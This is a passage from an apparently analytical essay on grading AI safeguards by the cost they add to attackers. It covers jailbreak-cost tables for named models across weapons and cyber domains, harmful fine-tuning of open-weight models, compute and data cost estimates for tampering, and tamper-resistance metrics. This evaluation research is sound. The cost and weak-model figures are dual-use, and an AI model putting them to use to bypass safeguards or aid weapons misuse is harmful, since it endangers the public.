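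A secret key with 12,528 possible values would have less than 14 bits. A much longer list might not have helped. Carlini and colleagues warn that an exponentially large number of random choices need not make an attack exponentially harder, because a single altered image can work against nearly all of those choices. Ciphers avoid this weakness because a key with one wrong bit does not reveal most of the message, so an attacker cannot approach the right key gradually.

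The original results from Xie and colleagues already showed that considering more combinations helped the attacker. One of their attacks left 97.4% accuracy when they designed it around a single combination, and 62.9% when they used 21. They had no evidence that accuracy would stop falling beyond 21.

The PixelDefend paper also dismissed a full attack on its defense, partly because of the computation required. It reported 46% accuracy, which Athalye and colleagues cut to 9% by approximating the computationally intensive part of the calculation. In both cases, the defenders estimated the computation needed for one method, and the attackers used another. Two examples cannot establish how often this happens, but they are a good reason to distrust a defender's estimate and a weaker reason to dismiss a measured increase in computation. If several skilled teams had tried to speed up an attack and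 it still took ten times as long, the history of bad estimates would not justify ignoring the difference.

### Where ordinary resources end

Applying the rule requires a boundary between ordinary and extraordinary resources, which proponents of this view do not define precisely. Nasr and colleagues treat a 24-hour run on a cluster as ordinary and computation beyond current technology as extraordinary. A defense that costs $10 million to defeat falls between the two. If the boundary is set near the limit of current technology, almost every machine learning defense is broken, and the rule cannot help anyone choose among them. If it is set lower, whether a defense is broken depends on who the attacker is.

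The 2018 paper objects to artificial limits, which leaves room for well-justified ones. Cryptographers choose such limits through a procedure called concrete security. As *A Quantitative Method for Evaluating Security Boundaries in Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) describes it, they first fix the most resources an attacker could have and the highest tolerable chance of success, then choose the smallest security parameter, such as a key length, that satisfies both. *Is the security of quantum cryptography guaranteed by the laws of physics?* (2018) applies the same reasoning to cost: if an attacker can spend at most C, users need protection only against attacks that cost C or less. Developers of a machine learning defense could state C in their threat model. The feasibility rule would then become a stricter form of the claim rule, in which the judge also asks whether C is realistic.

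Some limits on attackers are easy to justify because the defender can enforce them. Carlini and colleagues accept threat models that restrict the number of queries an attacker may send. A company that runs its own model can count queries and close accounts, but it cannot control what an attacker computes elsewhere. Once people can download a model, its developer cannot limit their queries either.

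Labor also makes it harder to define ordinary resources. More than 500 people took part in a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran with $20,000 in prizes. A criminal group could afford the prizes, but few individuals could organize such a contest. If only a crowd that large can break a defense, it is unclear whether the defense has been broken with ordinary resources.

The same paper shows how easily a judge could call a defense broken because of an attack that nobody has carried out. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the automated search succeeded in 75% of tests with no added defense and in 47% to 81% with one. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, such as several parallel runs, would produce a high success rate. They may be right, since results varied a lot from run to run. But the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, so a longer run would probably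 not have been enough. Until someone runs the larger attack, its expected success should not count as a break.

### Protection against weak attackers

Because the feasibility rule ignores attacker cost, it also leaves out protection against people with little skill or patience. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past every detector they tested, a detector being a filter that screens what a model reads or writes. They still consider detectors useful for blocking some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, so a company that removed its detector because it had been called "broken" would be misreading their findings.

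Their measurements do suggest that the defenses often add very little work for an attacker. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries without a defense and 14 to 46 with one. These medians omit the tests in which the search never succeeded, so they understate what the better defenses achieved. Even so, 46 queries would not deter a determined attacker. Two of the detectors also cut the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74% to 39%, which is a large loss for the sake of stopping amateurs.

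Other researchers want to record such differences in the threat model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computational effort and attack complexity to the definition of an attacker's capabilities. A paper using that definition could report that a defense is effective against someone with a laptop but useless against someone with a data center.

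For open-weight models, Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", in which nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. In the safety regime, slower fine-tuning can help prevent accidental misuse. The feasibility rule is not a reason to reject a safeguard meant only for that purpose, because the argument for the rule is about attackers who are trying to get around the safeguard.

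### Inputs altered repeatedly and weights altered once

Athalye and colleagues were writing about images, and an attacker usually has to repeat the work for each new image. A tampering attacker can fine-tune a model once and then use it indefinitely. If a defense multiplies the cost of an attack by m, the total costs for n uses are roughly:

altered images: m × c × n

altered weights: m × F + r × n

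Here c is the cost of altering one image without the defense, F is the cost of fine-tuning an unprotected model, and r is the cost of running the model once.

Suppose m is 60. Altering a million images, at one second each without the defense, would take almost two years of processor time instead of 12 days. Fine-tuning a model would cost $900 instead of $15, which adds about nine cents per use if the attacker uses it 10,000 times. For heavy users, the case against constant-factor protection is therefore stronger for weights than for images. But the attacker has to pay the full $900 upfront, which might stop someone who wants only one answer. The calculation also assumes that fine-tuning is the cheapest route, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people can manipulate prompts or internal activations for much less.

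The argument from the definition of robustness applies less well to tampering. An image attacker with unlimited computing power still has to respect the limit on pixel changes, so some images may be safe from any search. Carlini and colleagues exclude attackers who alter the model's weights from the scope of defenses against adversarial examples. A tampering attacker is limited only by a budget, which has the same function as the pixel limit in an image test. If the budget were rejected as artificial, no safeguard could pass the test.

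Carlini and Nasr also co-wrote *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) with Qi, Wei and colleagues. The paper describes higher costs for attackers as the promise of these safeguards, but cautions against relying on them too much in their current state. This objection is narrower than the one from 2018 because it treats added cost as a worthwhile aim and questions whether existing safeguards achieve it.

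## The view that a defense should be graded by the cost it adds

Locks and safes fail against anyone with enough time and the right tools, but people buy them because most thieves have neither. Supporters of the graded rule apply the same reasoning to machine learning. Since no safeguard stops every attacker, they ask how many each one stops. A safeguard that keeps out 95 attackers in 100 is much better than one that keeps out 5, even though someone with a rented computer can defeat both.

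### Safes and passwords

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, took this idea from analysts of physical security. A designer should compare the "work factor", which is the cost of getting around a protection mechanism, with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which is adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal but nearly useless against a fast computer. There are 26^4 = 456,976 possible passwords. A person who types one guess every five seconds would need 26 days without a break to try them all, while a computer that tests a million per second would finish in under half a second.

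Safes carry ratings based on a similar comparison. In the American system, the door of a TL-15 safe has held out for 15 minutes against testers with hand tools and portable power tools, and the door of a TL-30 safe for 30. Buyers understand that the safe can be opened, so they compare the rated time with how long a guard or the police would take to arrive. A downloaded model has no guard, so for open weights it is more useful to compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker is able and willing to spend.

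Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the work factor applies only imperfectly to computers. It is easy to calculate when an attacker can do no better than try every password. But many mechanisms fail in other ways, such as when somebody finds an error in the program, and nobody can reliably estimate how long finding an unknown error will take. Most machine learning defenses have this problem, because attackers usually defeat them with a new method instead of an exhaustive search.

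### Raising the price of harmful reuse

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, brought the idea to models that anyone can download. They wanted to make harmful fine-tuning so costly that an attacker would rather start from scratch, while leaving the model useful for its intended tasks. They separated the cost of data from the cost of computing. For data, they compared the released model with a blank one, which has the same design but random weights:

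data advantage = max M(f(θ, D)) − max M(f(θ′, D))

Here θ is the released model, θ′ is the blank one, and D is the attacker's set of examples. M is the score on the harmful task after the attacker applies a fine-tuning procedure f. Each maximum covers all the procedures the attacker can afford to try, so a bigger budget means a longer list. If the advantage is zero or less, the released model gives the attacker no head start. The measure for computing is the amount an attacker saves by starting from the released model:

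compute advantage = C(θ′, p) − C(θ, p)

C is the computing needed to reach a chosen score p on the harmful task. These definitions imply a limit to how much protection is worth adding. Once altering the model takes as much computing as building a new one, a sensible attacker will do that instead, so making the alteration harder adds no protection.

In a small experiment, they tried to prevent people from training a tiny language model to identify the gender of the subjects of professional biographies, while keeping it good at identifying professions. They first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because an untrained model could otherwise learn the gender task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker who fine-tuned the model for a few steps, then adjusted the original weights so that the simulated attack would have worked less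 well.

Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to resist test attacks of up to 1,000 steps. Even after trying 50 combinations of settings, the attacker did only about as well as with a blank model. An older method that did not simulate fine-tuning made no apparent difference. The result shows that such protection is possible in at least one simple case, but not that the method works on a large model or against a more inventive attacker. Henderson and colleagues also measured only the data advantage and left the cost of computing for later work.

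*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes strong from weak resistance. The distinction can be put in symbols. Let h(a, t) be the harmfulness of a model after t fine-tuning steps with method a, and let φ be the highest acceptable level:

strong resistance: h(a, t) ≤ φ for every method a and every t

weak resistance: h(a, t) ≤ φ for every method a and every t ≤ T

T is the attacker's budget in fine-tuning steps. Strong resistance is binary, but weak resistance can be scored by the largest T that satisfies the condition. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, no useful model has strong resistance, and safeguards can differ only in that score.

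The paper's own experiments established neither strong nor weak resistance. According to the paper, strong resistance would need a theoretical argument. Showing weak resistance would have required continuing the attacks for much longer, until the protection failed, and varying the training methods and settings widely. Researchers now report results in these terms more openly. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a safeguard called BECON and tests it against attacks with a range of learning rates and training lengths. It concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it", and that stronger resistance lowered overall performance. Under the graded rule this is a modest success, and a reader can weigh the delay against the lost performance.

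### Expert hours

Graded results are also common for jailbreaks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two years of tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. The institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested.

Two of those tests concerned biological misuse, on models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. A yes-or-no grade would mark both models as broken, and would do so even if the later jailbreak had taken 700 hours to find.

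A count can also hide differences within a single period. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours to find, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The Institute found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributed the differences mainly to the effort developers had put into safeguards. If so, a yes-or-no count gives developers little reason to make that effort, because a year of work on defenses may not change the verdict.

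The fortyfold figure is less reliable than it looks, because it compares only two models and the expert did different work on each. The earlier model had a weakness that was already public, so the expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying it. For the later model, the expert had to develop a new attack. The comparison leaves out the time someone else had spent discovering the public weakness. If someone published the newer attack, the next person might also need only minutes, unless the developer had fixed the problem by then. Still, the lack of a usable public attack is an improvement for the defender, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop one.

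### Dollars per jailbreak

Money makes it easier to compare a defense with attackers' budgets. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four models in July 2026 against attacks assembled from widely available techniques. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They then estimated what an attacker would spend to find one:

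cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The assumed attacker tries each candidate briefly and runs a full test only on those that look promising. The estimate also counts near-duplicates as a single weakness.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
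| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

"Over $14,200" means that the testers found no universal jailbreak, so they used a standard statistical rule to estimate a lower bound on the cost. If n random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3 in n. An attacker would expect to spend roughly $14,200 if the success rate were at that limit, so the real cost of this kind of search is probably higher.

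The dollar amounts depend heavily on assumptions about the attacker. Timm and colleagues call a safeguard weak if an attack costs less than $500, moderate from $500 to $5,000, and strong above that. On cyberattacks, Gemini's safeguard is moderate at $581. If the attacker skips the brief trials and fully tests every candidate, the cost rises to $6,200, which makes the safeguard strong.

The cost figure also depends on how cost is defined. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the research organization behind the leaderboard, puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok for cyberattacks at $24, which is the average spending per jailbreak found. The $206 in the table is the estimated cost of finding the first distinct jailbreak.

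Skill makes an even greater difference. Random combinations of techniques produced universal jailbreaks against Grok in 63 of 1,000 attempts (about 6%), while combinations chosen by an experienced tester worked in 385 of 500 (77%). At that rate, an expert would usually need only one or two tries. Neither approach produced a universal jailbreak against Claude or GPT.

Timm and colleagues describe their figures as relative comparisons, not absolute prices, which seems right. Changing the settings of their estimate changed the dollar amounts but not the ranking of the models, so the ranking is much better supported than any specific dollar cost of breaking a model.

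Some developers want to grade attacks as well as defenses. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published an early draft of a framework for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

### How many attackers a higher price excludes

To find out what an added cost is worth, one has to know something about the attackers. Suppose that a safeguard raises the cost of an attack from $100 to $10,000. An attacker's budget is the most that person is able and willing to spend, and S(c) is the share of would-be attackers whose budget is at least c. Then:

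share excluded = 1 − S($10,000) ÷ S($100)

Dividing by S($100) leaves out people who could not have afforded the attack in the first place. The table applies the formula to three invented populations of 1,000 would-be attackers.

| Budget | Mostly amateurs | Mixed | Mostly well-funded groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 900 | 600 | 100 |
| $100 to $9,999 | 95 | 370 | 100 |
| $10,000 or more | 5 | 30 | 800 |
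| Able to attack before the safeguard | 100 | 400 | 900 |
| Able to attack after it | 5 | 30 | 800 |
| Share excluded | 95% | 92.5% | 11% |

The safeguard stops the largest share of attackers in the amateur population, but that is only 95 people, because most amateurs could not have paid even $100. In the mixed population it stops almost four times as many. Among the well-funded groups it stops 100 and leaves 800, so it does little for a developer who is mainly concerned about such groups.

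A hundredfold increase in cost is not always equally valuable. In the mixed population, a safeguard that raised the cost from $10,000 to $1 million could exclude at most 30 people, compared with 370 for the original safeguard. Both would receive the same score if they were graded only by how many times they multiplied the cost.

The gain also depends on how quickly the number of attackers falls as the price rises. A hundredfold increase in price excludes 99% of attackers if each tenfold increase leaves a tenth of them, but only 75% if each leaves half.

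Counting attackers may be the wrong measure if some can do much more damage than others. Suppose that each of the 30 best-funded attackers in the mixed population would do 100 units of harm, and each of the other 370 would do 1. The safeguard would then reduce total harm from 3,370 units to 3,000, preventing about 11% of the harm while excluding 92.5% of the attackers.

Real budgets are hard to discover because attackers have good reason to hide them. Tse and colleagues partly address this by proposing four tiers of attackers, from ordinary users to groups with a model developer's resources, but a judge would still have to estimate how many attackers are in each tier and how much harm they could do. This is a serious practical difficulty for the graded rule, but the other rules do not avoid it. Under the feasibility rule, the judge has to decide which resources are ordinary, which also requires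 guessing who the attackers are.

A temporary barrier can be worth having too. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the cost of developing a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly. Defenders therefore cannot expect every model with a dangerous ability to have good safeguards forever. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay when malicious uses become cheap and common. This delay, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer", gives governments and others time to prepare. If the cost of an attack halved every year, a hundredfold increase would wear off in six to seven years.

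### Cheaper attacks that nobody has found

The most basic objection to the graded rule is that testers cannot measure the true cost of an attack. They can only report the cheapest attack they have found:

true cost ≤ cost of the cheapest attack found so far

New attacks can lower this figure but never raise it. This is true even of the "over $14,200" entries for Claude and GPT, which are lower limits only for a random search through one collection of attacks. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's behavior, which can be more powerful, so an attacker who knows a better method might pay far less.

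As supporters of the graded rule can point out, the other rules have the same weakness, since robust accuracy is an upper limit too. But the error can be much larger for costs. A new attack might reduce a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 30%, while a shortcut might reduce the cost of an attack from $10,000 to $10. A cost score therefore needs a record of the tests behind it, including who attacked the defense, for how long and by what methods, because a high score may only reflect weak testing.

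### Defenses that change places

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested 16 image classifiers with 15 attacks and plotted accuracy against the strength of the attack, measured in repetitions or queries. If one defense falls to zero accuracy after 100 repetitions and another after 10, they consider the first more resistant, although Athalye and colleagues would judge the two equally robust. But they also found that defenses could change rank as the number of repetitions, or the permitted change to the image, increased, so a comparison at one setting is not enough to show that one defense is better.

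Suppose safeguard A blocks 90% of harmful requests from someone who spends $100 but only 20% from someone who spends $10,000, while safeguard B blocks 70% and 60%, respectively. A is better if nearly all attackers have small budgets, and B is better if many have large ones. Averaging the two figures would put B ahead, 65% to 55%, whoever the attackers were.

The obvious remedy is to publish the whole curve instead of a single score, and to continue the attack long enough to see where it goes. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) did this for six defenses against harmful fine-tuning on four models. As the attack continued, harmfulness rose in all 72 runs with a defended model. With the fastest training setting on Llama-3.1, every defended version ended within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness score.

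The paper also recommends measuring the model's abilities alongside its harmfulness, as Hossain and colleagues do, and attacking an undefended model in the same way for comparison. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the cost the defense adds.

### Costs that deter nobody who matters

A safeguard can multiply the cost of an attack and still leave it cheap. If it raises the number of fine-tuning steps an attack needs from 20 to 2,000, its developers can report a hundredfold improvement. But Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also say it is unclear whether the difficulty of obtaining training data would deter attackers. Such a safeguard might discourage people who are merely curious, but it would stop hardly anyone with a serious plan.

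Attackers can also choose a different target. FAR.AI argues that someone whom one model refuses will probably try several others. If the models would be equally useful, the attacker's cost is that of the easiest:

attacker's cost = min(cost of breaking model 1, cost of breaking model 2, …)

On the July estimates, an attacker who wants help with chemical weapons and would accept any of the four models would pay $102, the price for Grok. Raising the price for Claude from $14,200 to $1 million would not affect that attacker. It would matter to someone who needs an ability that only Claude has, so good safeguards are most valuable on models that have no close substitute. Where substitutes exist, the developer of the model with the weakest safeguards can do the most good, and a graded comparison at least identifies that developer.

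Supporters can answer much of this objection by stating costs in money or labor instead of multipliers, and by specifying the attackers they have in mind. A developer worried about lone amateurs could then reasonably release a model whose safeguard costs $10,000 to defeat, while one worried about a well-funded weapons program should treat the same safeguard as absent.

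## What a number of fine-tuning steps measures

Researchers who test safeguards for open-weight models usually report how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstood, and seldom how much money or labor the attack required. Readers then compare these counts across papers as measures of the resources an attack requires, although 1,000 steps in one test can use far more data and computing than 1,000 steps in another.

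Steps are popular partly because they are convenient. Training software counts them automatically, the count does not depend on the hardware, and a tester can lengthen an attack by changing one number. Steps also suit mathematical work on the speed of training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, measure resistance by how soon an attack brings the average error on the attacker's data down to a chosen level, ε:

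resistance = smallest t for which (average error after t steps) ≤ ε

Tamirisa and colleagues gave their attacker's budget in steps but described the attackers they excluded by compute, so readers can't compare the two limits without converting one unit into the other.

### Tokens, operations and dollars

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each step trains the model on a batch of sequences, so:

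tokens = steps × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

A test of 1,000 steps with 8 sequences of 512 tokens per step uses about 4.1 million tokens. With 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the same number of steps uses about 131 million, or 32 times as many.

Real tests differ by similar amounts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the longest run and the largest batch in each of ten earlier papers. Łucki and colleagues (2024) went up to 3,000 steps with one sequence per batch, so they used at most 3,000 sequences. Tamirisa and colleagues stopped at 500 steps, a sixth as many, but used batches of up to 128, so they may have used 64,000 sequences, about 21 times as many.

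Token counts measure how much an attacker uses, not how far the attack gets. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned an ordinary model for 500 steps with batches of 4 and again with batches of 8. The second run used twice as many tokens, yet the model's safety and general ability changed in nearly the same way. In that narrow range, the number of steps predicted the outcome better than the number of tokens did, although the attacker still has to pay for the tokens.

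Computing cost follows from a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Roughly two operations per parameter go into processing a token, and four more into working out how to change the weights. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and an attack of 10,000 steps over 300 million tokens:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish in 31,000 seconds, or about nine hours. The attack would cost about $26 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, or $86 at $10 an hour.

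These inputs resemble the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered text related to biological threats out of a model's training data and then tried to teach the model that material. Each step used 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Ten thousand full steps would come to 328 million tokens, but the paper reports 305 million, so either the run was slightly shorter than 10,000 steps or some sequences were not full. The assumed speed is also reasonable, since each GPU averaged 5.58 × 10^14 operations per second during the model's original training.

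The running time fits the estimate less well. The paper reports about 17 hours on two GPUs for these attacks. If each run took that long, it used 34 GPU-hours, almost four times the estimate, and would cost $102 at the assumed price. If the figure covers all four runs, the average is 8.5 GPU-hours, very close to the estimate. The first reading is more natural, and fine-tuning often leaves processors partly idle, which could help explain the longer time.

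The rule of thumb also underestimates the computation used in the original training. It gives 2.3 × 10^22 operations for 550 billion tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues calculated 3.14 × 10^22 from the measured speed. They saved memory by recalculating some intermediate values instead of storing them, which raises the 6 in the formula to about 8 and probably explains most of the gap.

A count of operations is easier to compare between papers than a running time. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which concerns attacks through prompts, argues that the choice of processor, software and batching can change the running time by orders of magnitude without making the attack any harder. A count of operations also puts different activities, such as generating prompts and judging answers, on a single scale. But attackers rent hardware by the hour, so estimating the price of an attack still requires a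 realistic figure for how many operations the hardware performs per hour.

10,000 fine-tuning steps cost little on a model of this size, whether the right figure is $26 or $102. On a model with 100 times as many parameters, the same number of steps and tokens would cost between $2,600 and about $10,000.

### Data, skill and failed attempts

The price of one successful run leaves out most of what an attacker may have to pay for. O'Brien and colleagues regard good training data as a possible bottleneck. The creators of WMDP, the set of multiple-choice questions and documents used in many of these tests, spent over $200,000 on it. From this, O'Brien and colleagues infer that collecting such data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and that truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. The comparison is rough because the $200,000 also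 paid for thousands of multiple-choice questions that an attacker would not need. O'Brien and colleagues also say that the effect of dataset effort on an attack's success is poorly understood.

O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone able to run 100 fine-tuning steps almost certainly has the code, equipment and expertise to run thousands. The hard part is getting a first run to work, so a safeguard that only lengthens the run does little to exclude unskilled people.

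An attacker may also need many attempts to find settings that work. Hossain and colleagues ran a 40-trial search for each combination of model and attack, or 360 trials per model across nine attacks. A paper that reports only the best result might describe all of this as a single run of a few hundred steps.

An invented budget shows how these items compare:

total = data + labor + (trials × GPU-hours per trial × hourly price)

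$20,000 + $6,000 + (40 × 34 × $3) = $30,080

The data figure is at the low end of "tens of thousands", and the labor figure assumes 80 hours at $75. The successful run accounts for $102 of the total. A safeguard that doubled the length of every run would raise the attacker's total cost by 14%, while one that doubled the specialist data required would raise it by 66%, possibly without changing the number of steps.

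The budget probably overstates the cost of the search, since an attacker can abandon bad settings early. Its estimate of the data cost could also be ten times too high or too low. Even so, developers should find out which of these costs their safeguard raises before they report a number of steps.

### When the test stops before the safeguard breaks

Suppose that a safeguard "resists up to 10,000 steps". If the testers stopped there with the safeguard still working, they know only that this attack did not break it within 10,000 steps, and not whether it would fail soon afterward or never.

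Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. Rosati and colleagues use the term for runs that did not reach their error threshold within the 500-step budget. Under their definition, a model that never reaches the threshold has infinite resistance, but no finite experiment can distinguish infinite resistance from a breaking point slightly beyond the last step.

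A survival table uses both kinds of result. The one below covers ten imaginary safeguards, each tested once. Four broke, and the testers stopped the other six runs at different points.

| Steps | Safeguards still under test | Broke | Test stopped, unbroken | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| 500 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 30% |
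| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 30% |

At each row, the surviving share is multiplied by the fraction of safeguards still under test that did not break:

new share = old share × (1 − broken ÷ still under test)

At 1,000 steps, for example, one of the four remaining safeguards broke, so the share falls from 80% to 80% × 3/4 = 60%.

In the table, survival past 5,000 steps is only 30%. Simply counting verdicts would give 60%, because six of the ten safeguards were unbroken, but four of those six had never faced more than 500 steps. Leaving out the unbroken safeguards would be just as misleading in the other direction, since all the others failed. There is no information beyond 10,000 steps.

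The method assumes that the safeguards whose tests stopped early would have fared about as well as the rest. That assumption fails if testers give up sooner on safeguards that look strong, or if developers of weak ones choose short tests. The last few rows depend on only one or two safeguards. The method also requires steps of similar size, which are rare in published tests.

Recorded breaking points are often imprecise. Dahlgren and Muhamed measured their models every 100 steps, so a safeguard first recorded as broken at step 300 might have failed as early as step 201.

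Testers can look for the breaking point by running an attack for longer, but a different attack might succeed within the first 50 steps. Rosati and colleagues removed a skill from a small language model and needed 280 steps to restore it, but only 25 after rewriting the model in a form that gave the same outputs. A result of "more than 10,000 steps" is therefore a lower limit for the attack that the testers used, and doesn't establish the fewest steps that any attack would need.

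### How much ability must return

Testers also have to decide how much harmful ability must return before a safeguard counts as broken. The ability usually returns gradually, so the number of steps depends on this threshold. Suppose an unprotected model answers 45% of a set of hazardous questions correctly and the safeguarded one answers 25%, the score expected from guessing. During an attack, the score rises to 30% after 100 steps, 36% after 1,000 and 43% after 10,000. The safeguard lasts just under 1,000 steps if the threshold is half of the lost ability (a score of 35%), and 10,000 steps if it is nine-tenths (43%).

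*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests filtered training data against a standard of complete recovery, counting the fine-tuning needed to match a model trained on unfiltered text. This standard has a natural reference point, but an attacker might get what they want long before the model meets it. Partial recovery is a more cautious standard. Ideally, testers would choose the level at which a model begins to give real help with something dangerous, but they can't tell from a multiple-choice score where that level is.

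An attack could also raise the score by teaching the model to take tests, without restoring dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. They removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the choices alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% instead of 53%.

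The second half of the end point is how much general ability the attacker may destroy. Combining the two halves gives:

breaking point = smallest number of steps at which H ≥ h and G ≥ (1 − d) × G₀

The test counts an attack only if the model reaches a dangerous level of harmful ability without losing too much general ability. Hossain and colleagues set the largest tolerable loss at 10% for their main comparison. When they relaxed it to 20%, they found versions of several models that were more harmful, with especially large increases for two small models. A safeguard may therefore seem to last longer under a strict limit because the test rejects some of the attacks that succeed against it.

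General ability was measured with one test, MMLU-Pro. That seems adequate for finding serious damage, because when the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, the score on each of four other tests of general ability also fell by at least that much in 79% to 89% of cases.

The right value of d depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs a capable assistant for a long project cannot accept much damage to the model, but someone with a single question might accept a lot. An attacker could also use an unmodified model for ordinary work and the damaged one only for requests the first refuses. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks may succeed without preserving general ability.

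The result also depends on the baseline, G₀. Hossain and colleagues compare each model with itself before tampering. If a safeguard has already halved a model's general ability, an attack that preserves the remaining half passes the test, although the attacker ends up with a poor model. Measuring the loss against the original, unprotected model would avoid this, but damage that ordinary users also suffer would then count in the safeguard's favor.

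### Scoring the whole run

Instead of choosing an end point, testers can score everything that happens on the way. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that measuring a model only before and after an attack hides important differences, since a model that stays safe for 400 steps and one that fails at step 50 may end up in the same state. Their alternative, the tamper resistance integral, adds up a score over the whole course of fine-tuning:

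tamper resistance integral = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

T is the total number of steps. Safety is the error rate on the WMDP biology questions, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. In practice, both are measured every 100 steps up to 500, and the area under the curve is estimated from those measurements.

Suppose the product of safety and capability is 0.5 until the safeguard fails and 0.2 afterwards. Over 500 steps, failure at step 400 gives an area of 400 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.2 = 220, while failure at step 50 gives 115. Dahlgren and Muhamed report scores from 0.145 to 0.358, so they must have divided the area by the number of steps, T, to get an average. Dividing by T = 500 here gives scores of 0.44 and 0.23.

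The score is the integral of safety times capability over the run, so a model cannot earn a high score by being safe at one time and capable at another. For example, a model might have a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.2 for half of the run, then 0.3 and 0.7 for the other half. Multiplying the two averages would give 0.24. The integral gives 0.18, which better reflects a model that was never both safe and capable at the same time.

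This product can rank a safeguard that makes the model fall apart under attack below one that leaves the attacker with a working, dangerous model. Suppose the first safeguard leaves a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.2 after the attack, while the second fails and leaves a safety of 0.45 and a capability of 0.6. The products are 0.15 and 0.27, so the second safeguard scores higher on the integral. Hossain and colleagues would not count the attack on the first safeguard as a success. It scores low because Dahlgren and Muhamed's definition of tamper resistance requires general ability to survive the attack. That definition fits accidental damage by harmless users better than deliberate misuse.

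General ability also affects the ranking in other ways. Phi-3-Mini, an ordinary small model, came first, ahead of three versions of Llama 3 with special safeguards. The version protected by the method of Tamirisa and colleagues came last, with a score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. Guessing on four-choice questions gives a safety of about 0.75, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer.

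Small differences in the score mean little. The best of the three safeguarded models scored 0.321, and the unprotected model Dahlgren and Muhamed compared it with scored 0.316. Halving the batch size changed the unprotected model's score by 0.022, more than four times that gap. The unprotected model was also a slightly newer release, Llama 3.1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the safeguard.

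The integral also does not remove the problem of censoring. With T at 500, a safeguard that would fail at step 501 gets the same score as one that would last forever. Each step used 8 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, so 500 steps used at most about 8 million tokens, compared with 305 million in the longest runs by O'Brien and colleagues.

### Compared with what

The obvious baseline for an attack on a safeguarded model is the same attack on that model without the safeguard. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) uses this baseline and estimates that fine-tuning a locked model to a given quality takes at least 6.4 times as much compute as fine-tuning the unlocked one. Part of the increase comes from each step using more compute, about 8 operations per parameter and token instead of 6, so comparing only step counts would understate the protection.

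This comparison does not work when the safeguard removes an ability that the unprotected model already has. Rosati and colleagues measured how many steps a very small language model needed to reach a target accuracy from four starting points:

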